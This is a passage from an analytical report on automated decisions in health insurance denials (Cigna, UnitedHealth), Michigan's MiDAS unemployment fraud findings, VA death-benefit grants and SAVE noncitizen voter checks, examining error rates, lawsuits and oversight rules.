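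Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not pursue either of the surviving claims. A Cigna medical officer had declared that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter to the patient and the doctor, and that the company had sent no such letters to these three. The court could consider evidence on this point, and the patients had none to contradict the declaration. They suspected that Cigna was hiding its use of PxDx, but patients cannot see how an insurer has processed a bill and can hardly collect evidence of it before the insurer has to hand over its documents.

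Lawyers for another patient, Randall Rentsch, had written that a 2016 denial letter mentioned PxDx. The court therefore found that he had known enough to sue years earlier, and dismissed his unfair competition claim as too late. Five weeks later, in its answer to the complaint, Cigna denied having sent him the letter.

The patients chose not to amend their complaint, and the case moved on to the exchange of evidence. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Lawyers began questioning Cigna's witnesses in April, in coordination with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*. Only two patients, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh, remained as plaintiffs. The two sides asked the judge to set a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to file their arguments for a class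 action. The trial was scheduled for 30 November 2027.

Even a trial might not show how many of the denials were wrong. The patients' legal claim for unpaid benefits is no longer part of the case, and the two remaining claims concern how Cigna made its decisions. The patients could win by proving that no doctor really decided their insurance claims, even if a careful doctor would have denied every one.

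### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, an entry in Georgetown Law's litigation tracker, describes an allegation that a reviewer can have plenty of time and still be unable to change the outcome. The estates of patients whose insurer had stopped paying for care after a hospital stay sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in 2023. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run with Medicare funding.

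The software in dispute, nH Predict, compares a patient with records of earlier patients and estimates how long they will need care, for instance in a nursing home. Unlike the fixed list in PxDx, this is a statistical prediction, which can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong for one person. If similar patients stayed 17 days on average, many of them will have needed 25.

Staff therefore need to be able to depart from the estimate. The families allege that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth told employees to keep nursing home stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and disciplined those who did not. On a 17-day stay, 1 percent is about four hours. If the allegation is true, an employee could read the whole file, conclude that the patient needed another week and still have little freedom to approve it. UnitedHealth responds that the tool only helps staff, families and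 care providers plan, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

In February 2025, the Minnesota court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. As in the Cigna case, the insurer's own wording was important. UnitedHealth's plan documents described clinical staff and physicians as making the decisions, so the court could ask whether the company had kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover. This ruling, too, was on allegations and did not establish whether employees could overrule the prediction.

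Settling the two cases requires different evidence. For PxDx, it would help to know how long each batch was open on a doctor's screen and what the screen displayed. For nH Predict, it would be more useful to have records of how often staff approved care beyond the predicted date and what happened to staff who did so.

### Why appeals say little about the error rate

Patients can appeal a denial, and insurers point to this as a safeguard. Cigna says its medical directors can and do overturn denials when an appeal shows that a test was necessary. The families suing UnitedHealth, however, allege that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, and conclude from this that nH Predict is wrong about 90 percent of the time.

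Neither argument works if few people appeal. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. Clarkson Law Firm puts the share at roughly 0.2 percent, but that figure comes from 2021 data on Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not from PxDx denials. Cigna's estimate is more relevant, though it was only a forecast.

Suppose patients appeal 5 percent of 300,000 denials and win 80 percent of those appeals (the 80 percent is an invented figure). Then 12,000 of 15,000 appeals succeed. If the appeal decisions are all correct, at least 4 percent of the denials were wrong. Nobody has examined the other 285,000, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4 percent to 99 percent. Both extremes are implausible, but the appeals alone can't narrow the range.

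The people who appealed probably weren't typical of everyone with a denial, so the 80 percent overturn rate isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate. A patient with a strong case and a helpful doctor is more likely to appeal, which makes the overturn rate higher than the error rate. But many patients with strong cases will pay a $200 bill rather than appeal. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, told ProPublica that patients "will grumble but still write a check". Others have no reason to appeal a wrong denial, because their doctor is in Cigna's network and they never receive a bill.

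Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his records and upheld the denial because they showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although only a test could have shown one. He then went to an independent reviewer, who decided seven months after the blood test that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Van Terheyden was a physician and unusually persistent, and statistics that stopped at the first appeal would count his denial as correct. His case also suggests that a doctor who opens the file will not always correct the software's mistake.

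A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless. The patient's doctor may have sent records that the insurer had not seen, or corrected a wrong code. Similarly, second readers in the skin cancer evaluation overturned more than a third of the software's planned discharges but found few cancers. An insurer that makes its first decision without asking for the patient's records will have more reversals based on new information, and patients who don't appeal won't benefit from them.

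Independent doctors could measure the error rate by auditing a random sample of all the denials against the full medical records. A sample of just 400 cases would estimate it to within about 5 percentage points. The 2.1 million pages that Cigna produced may help to show how PxDx worked, but they will not establish the error rate without such an audit.

### Rules on what the reviewer must consider

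The federal government and California have both adopted rules about how insurers decide what is medically necessary. The Medicare agency proposed the federal rule in December 2022, three months before ProPublica's article about PxDx, so it was not a reaction to that news. The rule applies to Medicare Advantage plans from 2024. An insurer must base each decision on the patient's medical history, the recommendations of the patient's doctor and the clinical notes. A physician or another suitable health professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the case before the insurer denies care as medically unnecessary.

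In guidance issued in February 2024, the agency applied this to software like nH Predict. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. Staff must first reassess the patient's condition. This gives reviewers grounds to depart from the predicted date, although it does not directly forbid employers from setting targets that discourage reviewers from doing so.

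California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, goes further by barring software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional may do so, after considering the recommendation of the patient's own doctor, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. The older section that Drozd applied specified who had to make the decision, which left Cigna room to argue that a doctor's signature was enough. SB 1120 also specifies what that person must consider, and a review of only codes and a coverage policy would probably not satisfy it.

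The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so it applies even to systems too simple to be called AI. It also applies to reviews done after treatment, such as PxDx reviews. However, state insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, even if a company like Cigna administers them.

Neither rule sets a minimum time for a review. A regulator who suspects that doctors are approving denials without reading them would still have to prove it from the insurer's records, such as how long each file was open. SB 1120 opens the software to inspection and requires insurers to review its performance periodically, but it does not require them to check a random sample of denials against patients' full records.

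## Benefit decisions made without a caseworker

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud, determine that they had committed it and start collecting the money, in many cases without any staff member looking at the file. At Cigna, by contrast, a doctor signed each denial. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) also uses software to decide cases from start to finish. That software can grant a monthly payment to families of veterans who died because of their military service, but it cannot deny one. The Michigan and VA systems both apply fixed rules, with no sign of machine learning.

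### From a wage report to a garnished pay cheque

Michigan's system was called MiDAS, short for Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan gave a detailed account of it, based on evidence, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a December 2020 opinion in a lawsuit by five people the agency had accused. The judge wrote that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", or chains of if-then rules, that the agency had written.

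Suppose a worker earned $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks, truthfully reporting no wages (the wages are invented). The case could go like this:

1. The employer reported wages of $6,500 for the quarter, without a weekly breakdown. The agency spread this evenly over all 13 weeks, which made $500 a week.
2. MiDAS compared the $500 with the zero that the worker had reported for the weeks on benefits, and flagged the discrepancy.
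3. MiDAS sent the worker a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had opted for electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and people who received paper had 14.
4. If the worker did not reply in time, MiDAS recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the worker had also stated that nothing was intentional.
5. MiDAS sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. The worker had 30 days to appeal.
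6. If no appeal came, MiDAS added interest and arranged to intercept the worker's tax refunds. If these did not cover the debt, the agency took money out of the worker's wages.

The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeals decision in the same lawsuit, quotes the questionnaire. The form asked people whether they had intentionally given false information, and then why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The options included "I needed the money" and "I thought my employer reported my earnings for me". The form did not explain what the agency suspected or, unlike the form it replaced, warn people that the agency would treat silence as fraud. Fraud depends on intent, which MiDAS had no way to establish.

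Many people were slow to find out about these decisions because MiDAS searched records going back six years before its launch, so it often wrote to people who had long since found work, moved house or stopped checking their online account. The 2019 decision describes a system that sent no emails at all, but at that stage the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Later evidence was more mixed. The agency had emailed Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named plaintiff, who admitted deleting some of its notifications because she was no longer claiming benefits. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits, plus a penalty of $28,380.

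Staff could carry out most of the steps themselves, and an examiner had opened the case against Cahoo. In the case records, "batch" next to a stage meant that MiDAS had moved the case on automatically. The final stages of the case against another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, are all marked "batch". They followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the findings against Mendyk.

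### Advice the agency did not take

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company that worked on the project, had proposed that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner review it. This would have been safer than what the agency built, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the software. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too harsh on claimants. Examiners under that kind of pressure might have approved most of MiDAS's recommendations.

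Spreading wages was also CSG's idea, but CSG had recommended it only for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant had no credible figures.

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the agency's director switched off the automatic fraud findings around August 2015, after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. In September, a U.S. Department of Labor official wrote to her that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud findings. She replied that her staff had spent countless hours searching the federal rules without finding that restriction. The department formally found a violation in November.

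### Counting the wrong findings

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a first review of 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone. The agency conducted the review with the US Department of Labor and found no fraud in 20,965 of the cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). In its 2019 decision, the appeals court attributed the review to the state's Auditor General, apparently by mistake.

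The agency then turned to cases in which staff had played some part. In May 2017, it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 percent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The final results followed in August, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

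| | Decided by software alone | Referred to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Early results | 93% of 22,427 reversed | 47.5% of 14,454 reversed |
| Final results | 85% of 40,195 reversed | 44% of 22,589 reversed |

In the final figures for both groups combined, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 cases, or 70 percent. Several later accounts apply the 93 percent to every MiDAS case, which the final results don't support. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, for example, gives an error rate of 93 percent for more than 60,000 findings. If the first 22,427 cases are all among the 40,195 and their outcomes did not change, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the rest. This figure is rough because the agency seems to have moved some cases between the two groups. It counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement in May but only 22,589 by August.

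A reversal also doesn't always mean the accusation was baseless. According to the agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but not to pay a penalty of several times the amount. In other cases, the agency reversed findings because it no longer had valid evidence. The Department of Labor had disallowed the spreading of wages, so the agency dropped these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. Some people who had concealed wages probably had their findings reversed as a result. Even so, the agency had penalized tens of thousands of people for fraud without evidence that could support the penalties.

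The review covered only people who had not appealed. Another 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the total, had ended in an appeal. MiDAS also had effects beyond the penalties. In July 2017, the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to an Associated Press report carried by Michigan Public (2017).

### What the staff added

The final error rate was 85 percent for cases the software decided alone and 44 percent for cases that involved staff. Staff involvement did not necessarily cause the difference, because the two groups contained different cases. The agency has not explained how it chose cases for investigators, and it may well have sent them the ones with stronger evidence of fraud. If 56 percent of the investigators' cases involved real fraud, compared with 15 percent of the cases the software decided alone, an accurate later review would produce exactly the published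 reversal rates even if investigators had approved every accusation without reading it.

The figures could also understate the investigators' contribution. The review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it left out accusations that investigators had rejected. If they had rejected another 20,000 false accusations, the 44 percent would not have changed. To measure their contribution, the agency would have had to send investigators a random sample of flagged cases, leave the rest to the software, and compare how many innocent people in each group were penalized.

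The 44 percent is still informative because it means about 9,900 findings were reversed on a second review, even though a member of staff had been involved in each. The reasons published in May help explain this. In 72 percent of the reversals up to that point, the agency had originally relied on spreading quarterly wages over the weeks. That was official policy, so an investigator who followed it would have reached the same wrong result as MiDAS. Staff also used the same logic trees as the software, and these required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not return the questionnaire. Review by someone who has to apply the software's rules is nominal, even with plenty of time for each file, because that person can correct a typing error or a mix-up between two claimants but not a bad rule.

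Another 15 percent of those reversals, about 1,000 cases, came after the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new. A phone call or a letter that reached the right address might have prevented these findings.

### Settlements and rulings

The US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process, which normally includes telling the person what the state plans to do and giving them a chance to object. Michigan settled *Zynda v. Arwood*, the first of three main lawsuits over MiDAS, in 2017, agreeing to suspend collection in the automated cases and review the fraud findings. The state also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, and cut the maximum penalty from 400 to 100 percent of the overpayment.

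In Cahoo's lawsuit, the federal appeals court initially sided with the people accused. It held in 2019 that, if their allegations were true, any reasonable official would have known the agency was violating their rights, even though a computer had made the decisions. By the time the case returned to the court, the trial judge had refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected, and only four plaintiffs remained. The evidence showed that the agency had not cut off ongoing benefits to any of the four. MiDAS had sent each of them a questionnaire and notices, and the agency took their money or refused them new benefits only months or years later.

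In 2023, the Sixth Circuit held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that the two remaining agency supervisors were immune from the claim because no earlier case had made it clear that the procedure used on these four plaintiffs was unlawful. The court expressly left open whether the questionnaires and notices had violated the Constitution. In 2021, the trial judge had found that the forms did not adequately inform people that they were accused of fraud.

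The third lawsuit produced the largest payment. Grant Bauserman had protested a $19,910 demand on time, but the agency intercepted his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it declared its own findings "null and void" and later returned the money. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven judges held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their right to due process under the Michigan constitution. Two of the three dissenters argued that only the legislature can create that right to sue for damages. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts can sometimes award damages, but she concluded that the test did not justify damages in this case. As in the 2019 federal decision, the court assumed that the allegations were true.

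The state then settled for $20 million, and a court approved the agreement in January 2024 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). About 3,000 people shared the money, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. They were a small minority of those the agency had wrongly accused, because an earlier ruling had limited the lawsuit to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). Others received refunds, which totalled $20.8 million by 2019.

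Kohl, a law professor who has represented people accused by MiDAS, writes that an unspecified number of them were still losing wages years later because they had missed the 30-day deadline and the agency treated their cases as final.

### Death benefits granted by software

The VA's software handles claims for Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly tax-free payment to a surviving spouse, child or parent. Usually, the veteran must have died of a "service-connected" disability, meaning an injury or illness that the VA attributes to military service. The VA began phasing in automation for these claims in May 2020. The software reads the application and the death certificate and checks the data against its rules. If everything fits, it grants the claim, authorises the payment and writes the letter to the family without needing a member of staff.

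If the software cannot grant a claim, the claim goes to an office in Philadelphia instead of being refused automatically. Different employees there gather the evidence and make the decision. These claims go to people who know they are responsible for them, unlike the VA medical orders that vanished into a queue in Spokane.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The team estimated that 8,119 of the 8,488 grants were within the scope of the review. It randomly sampled 80 in which high blood pressure had caused or contributed to the death and 80 with other causes. Early tests had suggested that the blood pressure cases were riskier, so the team sampled them more heavily, then weighted the results to match their actual share of about 12 percent.

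| Problem | Decisions in the sample | Estimate for all 8,119 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision does not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 |
| Decision lacks the long explanation then required | 159 | 8,107 |
| Letter omits findings in the family's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary sheet in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 |

The inspector general mostly reported the lower end of each estimate to be cautious, so the main finding is that at least 8,000 decisions or letters had a deficiency. Most of these deficiencies did not affect payments, and the evidence supported most of the grants. Staff who decided claims by hand often left out the long explanation too, and the VA stopped requiring it in March 2025. The missing findings could matter more, because once the VA accepts that a death was service-connected, that finding normally binds later decision-makers,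 and a family that doesn't know about it can't cite it in a dispute.

The figures on wrong payments are also lower limits. The inspector general reported that at least 2 percent of decisions had legal errors that changed the payment, and that these errors totaled at least $2.7 million. The best single estimates are 418 decisions, or about 5 percent, and $6.7 million. The sample included only nine such cases, so the 90 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from 124 to 713 decisions and from $1.6 million to $11.8 million.

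In one case, a veteran died in 2023 of acute respiratory failure and chronic lung disease, with heart failure as a contributing condition, according to the law firm CCK Law. None was service-connected. The software approved the family's claim two days after they applied, and $22,692 was wrongly paid, Task & Purpose reports. The software's other errors in the nine cases included failing to verify that the claimant was eligible, setting the wrong start date, and leaving out an extra payment for surviving spouses who need a caregiver. The $2.7 million therefore includes underpayments as well as overpayments.

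The inspector general did not take a matching sample of death claims that staff had decided, so the review can't show whether the software makes more mistakes than people do. For a different kind of case, a separate review, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA’s Processing of Adverse Actions for Service-Connected Disability Compensation* (2026), estimated that staff had made at least one error in 34 percent of 27,100 cases about reducing a veteran's disability payments. Some of those errors may have been procedural, so the 34 percent is not the share of wrongful reductions.

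### A checklist for the software

The VA checks samples of its automated decisions, but with a different checklist from the one it uses for staff decisions. The checklist for automated claims covers whether the software read the data correctly, whether it followed its rules and whether the grant was right. It doesn't cover whether the decision lists the evidence or whether the letter contains what the law requires. This helps explain how a fault could affect nearly every decision for years. In April 2020, an analyst reported that the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The VA closed the report that month without changing anything, because it considered the decision and letter sufficient together.

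In its response, the VA argued that the two checklists will never be identical, because the one for staff is designed to catch human variation, which software with fixed rules doesn't have. This is reasonable, because software that formats one letter correctly will probably format the next thousand correctly, and checking each one would waste time. But the same consistency means that a faulty rule affects every case it covers until somebody rewrites it. Checking whether the software followed its rules will not reveal that a rule is wrong. Another VA programme had this problem with burial benefits. According to MeriTalk, the inspector general estimated that 83 percent of 12,500 automated claims there contained an error. The title of the VA Office of Inspector General's report, *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025), attributes some of the errors to late software updates.

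The VA also objected to the sampling. It read the report as claiming that blood pressure cases were more prone to error, and asked how the inspector general had established this. The inspector general answered that the report does not claim this. Judging from the published weights, five of the nine wrong payments seem to have been in the blood pressure group and four in the other. With 80 cases in each group, the difference is not meaningful, so the VA has little reason to concentrate on blood pressure.

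The VA's position on the main finding is hard to reconcile with what its staff said. In its formal response, the VA maintains that the automated decisions comply with all legal requirements, and that the law does not specify how many favourable findings to list or where. But in spring 2025, the staff who run the programme had already agreed with the inspector general's findings on evidence and favourable findings.

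The 2022 PACT Act called for the VA to give Congress a plan for following certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The VA's plan did not mention that software was granting death claims without any human involvement. Its lawyers had advised that the principles were aspirations rather than requirements. By July 2026, the VA had revised its checklist and consulted its lawyers again, and the inspector general had closed the two recommendations to do so. A third recommendation, to bring the decisions and letters fully into line with the law, remains open, according to the page for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims*.

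### Granting and accusing

When the VA's software wrongly grants a claim, the government bears most of the cost, about $16,000 per wrong payment on the inspector general's estimates. The family may suffer later if the VA stops the payments or asks for the money back. When MiDAS wrongly found fraud, the cost fell on someone who had recently been out of work, and the penalty could make it five times the disputed benefits. Carr lists people who lost their homes to foreclosure, had their cars repossessed or went bankrupt, and a refund years later does not undo those harms. This difference alone can make an error rate that is tolerable for grants unacceptable for accusations, and it is the main argument for rules that let software approve a benefit but not refuse one.

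The two kinds of error are also found in different ways. A family that receives a benefit it does not qualify for usually has no way of knowing, especially if the letter doesn't explain which evidence the VA relied on. Even a family that does know has little reason to report it. Complaints are therefore almost useless for finding wrong grants, and an agency has to examine a random sample to find them, as the inspector general did.

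In Michigan, appeals mostly failed to correct false accusations. The agency later reviewed the cases of people who had not appealed and reversed about 44,000 findings. Many of these people learned of the accusation when a tax refund failed to arrive, long after the 30 days to appeal were over. A right to appeal is a weak safeguard if the agency can't be sure that the person has received the accusation. MiDAS treated a failure to respond as an admission of guilt, when the notice could just as easily have gone to an old address.

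The agency also had less reason to notice these errors than to notice overpayments, which raise its costs and which auditors look for. False accusations brought in money. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. I have seen no evidence that officials wanted false findings. But they could not tell from the fund's growth whether the software was catching more fraud or making more false accusations. In August 2015, officials were still describing MiDAS as a success that saved money and rooted out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015).

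A favourable decision can also be partly adverse. If the VA's software grants a widow's claim but leaves out the caregiver payment, she receives too little money. The software treats this as a favourable decision, so her case does not go to the staff in Philadelphia. She has reason to object only if she knows the extra payment exists. To protect people like her, an agency would have to let software close a case only when it grants everything the person could be entitled to, and send partial grants to a caseworker.

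## Voters flagged as noncitizens by a federal database

Checking US voter rolls for noncitizens involves three levels of government, whereas in the Michigan case a single agency ran the software, made the accusations and collected the money. A federal agency searches its databases, state officials receive the names, and county officials usually decide who stays registered. Each state has its own rules for how to treat flagged voters before that decision, so the same search result can immediately stop a person from voting in one state and only prompt a paperwork check in another.

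The federal system is called SAVE, short for Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs it. SAVE matches records between databases and does not use machine learning to determine who is a citizen.

### How a citizen can look like a noncitizen

SAVE dates from 1986, and agencies mostly used it to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. It was little use for checking voter rolls, because officials had to pay for each search and needed each voter's immigration number, which registration forms don't ask for. In March 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security to give states free access to citizenship data. USCIS linked SAVE to Social Security records so states could upload entire voter rolls and search by name, date of birth and the last four digits of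 a Social Security number. A USCIS official said his team had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks, according to an investigation by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica.

Suppose a woman moved to Texas on a green card in 2012 and became a citizen in 2019 (the person is invented). SAVE could flag her like this:

1. She got a Social Security number soon after arriving, and the Social Security Administration recorded her as a noncitizen.
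2. USCIS recorded her naturalisation in 2019, but nobody updated the Social Security entry.
3. Texas uploads its voter roll. SAVE looks at the Social Security entry first and finds the old status.
4. SAVE then searches other databases. The Department of Homeland Security has a record of her naturalisation, but a search for it needs her immigration number, which SAVE can't always find.
5. If no newer record turns up, Texas receives her name as a potential noncitizen.

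SAVE can also fail to confirm people who became citizens through their parents. Anthony Nel came to Texas from South Africa at age 8 and became a citizen automatically when his parents naturalised. USCIS warns in a fact sheet that SAVE may not confirm people like him if they have no certificate of citizenship and Social Security does not list them as citizens, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*. The same article describes an October 2025 privacy assessment in which the department explained that SAVE has several stages of review but that a search by Social Security number "does not allow for a second and third step review". States use this kind of search for their voter rolls.

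### Missouri suspended voters first

Missouri initially searched the database for only about 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to doubt. In early November 2025, after the first results came back, USCIS told Missouri and four other states that some of the people it had identified as noncitizens were citizens, and sent corrections. Missouri then sent its counties lists based on the corrected data. The lists for seven of the ten most populous counties contained more than 1,200 names.

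The secretary of state's office promised to verify the names. But before anyone at the state had confirmed whether these voters were noncitizens, the office told local officials to change their status so that they temporarily could not vote.

County clerks found mistakes almost immediately. In Boone County, a member of the clerk's staff had helped the second person on the list register at his naturalisation ceremony and had initialled his form. About 70 clerks from both parties complained to the speaker of the Missouri House. The St. Louis election board followed its lawyer's advice not to change its voters' status.

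In January 2026, the state sent out much shorter lists and told counties to restore the voters whom SAVE had flagged in error. A USCIS official had told Missouri that SAVE could now search passport data, which is more up to date for some people born abroad. Wrongly suspended voters got the right to vote back without doing anything, but they could have gone about two months without it, and some may never have known. Zuzana Kocsisova, a citizen since 2019, learned from a reporter that she had been on the first list.

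Missouri later gave voters more warning. It sent letters to about 1,000 people and gave them 90 days to respond to their local election office, according to KCUR's *Missouri can keep using disputed federal voter database to review eligibility* (2026). The consequences of not answering seem to depend on the county, since the state's spokeswoman said only that local offices would "act as appropriate". Brianna Lennon, the Boone County clerk, has said she won't remove anyone purely because of a SAVE flag.

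### Texas left the checking to its counties

Texas uploaded its whole roll of more than 18 million registrations, and SAVE flagged 2,724 people. In October 2025, the secretary of state's office sent the names to 177 counties without reviewing them, saying it isn't an investigative agency. Jane Nelson, then secretary of state, wrote that she had told counties to treat the results as "weak matches" so that they would investigate for themselves.

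The state did not specify what an investigation should involve. Most of the 112 counties that were in touch with their professional association relied on mailing notices to voters, few of whom replied. In those counties, the voter was often the first person to examine the evidence. Under the Texas Secretary of State's procedure, a voter who does not respond within 30 days loses their registration but can get it back immediately by showing proof of citizenship at an elections office or polling place. As in Michigan, failing to respond counted against people who might never have read the notice. Nel's notice came in a white envelope that looked to him like junk mail, and he missed the deadline while waiting for a new passport, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration promotes program to check voter eligibility*.

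Texas had better evidence in its own files. The Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, keeps copies of the passports and other documents that people have shown it. On 4 May 2026, more than six months after sending the 2,724 names to the counties, the secretary of state's office asked the department to check them. The department finished on 16 June. Later that summer, the state told counties to reinstate voters whose citizenship these records confirmed, without the voters having to do anything, according to The Texas Tribune. If Texas had done this six-week check first, many citizens would never have received a notice.

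Both states acted on unconfirmed flags, but they harmed different people. Missouri's instruction affected every citizen on the list, including those who could have proved their status the same day. In Texas, citizens who replied in time kept their registration, so the process mainly harmed people who missed the letter or didn't have the right documents.

Other states use the flag differently again:

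| State | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|
| Ohio | A new law requires counties to cancel the registration "promptly" once the secretary of state identifies the person as a noncitizen |
| Kansas | The state investigates first. Once it passes a name to the county, the person can still vote, but officials set the ballot aside and may not count it |
| North Carolina | The county must offer a hearing before it cancels a registration |
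| Georgia | Most of the 2,500 people flagged were already "pending" and can vote if they bring identification and proof of citizenship |
| Utah | State staff check their own records, then write to the people they can't confirm |

The Georgia figures come from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The hunt for noncitizen voters in Georgia yields few results* (2026). Utah did the most checking before contacting anyone, according to FactCheck.org's *Flaws in Government Tool to ID Noncitizen Voters*. Officials compared 2 million voters with driving licence records, which left the citizenship of 71,314 unclear. A SAVE check reduced that number to 8,836, and staff review reduced it to 486. The state sent letters only to those 486 people. It confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted, but only 52 people replied, so the other 434 may include unidentified noncitizens.

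### What the counties found

The error counts depend heavily on who looked and where. These are the main ones with a known denominator:

| Place | People flagged | Citizens among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | at least 11 | 11% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | at least 12 | 14% |
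| Moore County, Texas | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Potter County, Texas | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Duval County, Texas | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| All of Texas, by September 2026 | 2,724 | 578 | 21% |

The Missouri figures are the number of names that disappeared from the lists in January, on the assumption that the state removed them because they were citizens. The statewide Texas count comes from *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* (Contreras, 2026).

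SAVE also found people who should not have been registered. In Denton County, 14 of the 84 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens, and election workers had registered them anyway. None had voted. *Registered Boone County voters sent letters questioning their citizenship status* (Patton, 2026) reports that two of the 33 people still on Boone County's list had asked the clerk to remove them by October 2026. Missouri's director of election integrity testified in April that the state had already removed more than 300 people who were not citizens. The state has not published a count confirming this. Those removals can't have come from unanswered letters, because many of the letters had gone out only the week before the testimony.

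The replies in Denton County don't establish how many of the flagged voters were citizens. By December 2025, 14 people had proved their citizenship, 14 had said they were noncitizens, and the county had cancelled the other 56 registrations for lack of a response. (The later investigation gives 12 proven citizens instead of 14, without explaining the difference.) About half of the people whose status became clear were citizens, but that share can't be applied to the other 56, because citizens had much more reason to reply. At least one of the 56, Nel, was a citizen.

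The figures for Travis County conflict more seriously. The Texas Tribune reports that the county learned in December 2025 that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had proved their citizenship to the Department of Public Safety. Michigan Public reports that a quarter had registered through that department. The Washington Times (2026), citing a county filing, reports that the department had verified the citizenship of 65.

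The first two figures are compatible, because someone can register at a licence office that has no proof of their citizenship on file. The figure of 65 does not fit with either. If it were right, Travis County would have 4 percent of the people flagged in Texas but 11 percent of the confirmed citizens. That is possible, but the figure of 11 is better supported as a minimum, because the Tribune traces it to the department's own data. A county breakdown of the 578 would probably settle the question.

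The statewide figure also rose. In February 2026, the Tribune and ProPublica found that "more than 5%" of the people flagged in the 97 Texas counties that supplied data were citizens. By September, after officials had looked in more places, the state's figure was 21 percent of the whole list, which had not changed.

The 21 percent figure is a minimum. Texas has referred another 117 people for investigation of possible noncitizen voting, which leaves about 2,000 without a published outcome. Many of these are probably noncitizens who never voted. The head of the association of county election officials said that more than half of those flagged appeared to be inactive voters with no voting history, and the state's elections director said that most of SAVE's data agreed with the licence records. That agreement is limited evidence, because someone who got a licence on a green card and naturalised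 later can appear as a noncitizen in both databases. Nelson wrote to USCIS in April 2026 that some licence records were out of date, according to The Texas Tribune.

### Rare errors, but a large share of the flags

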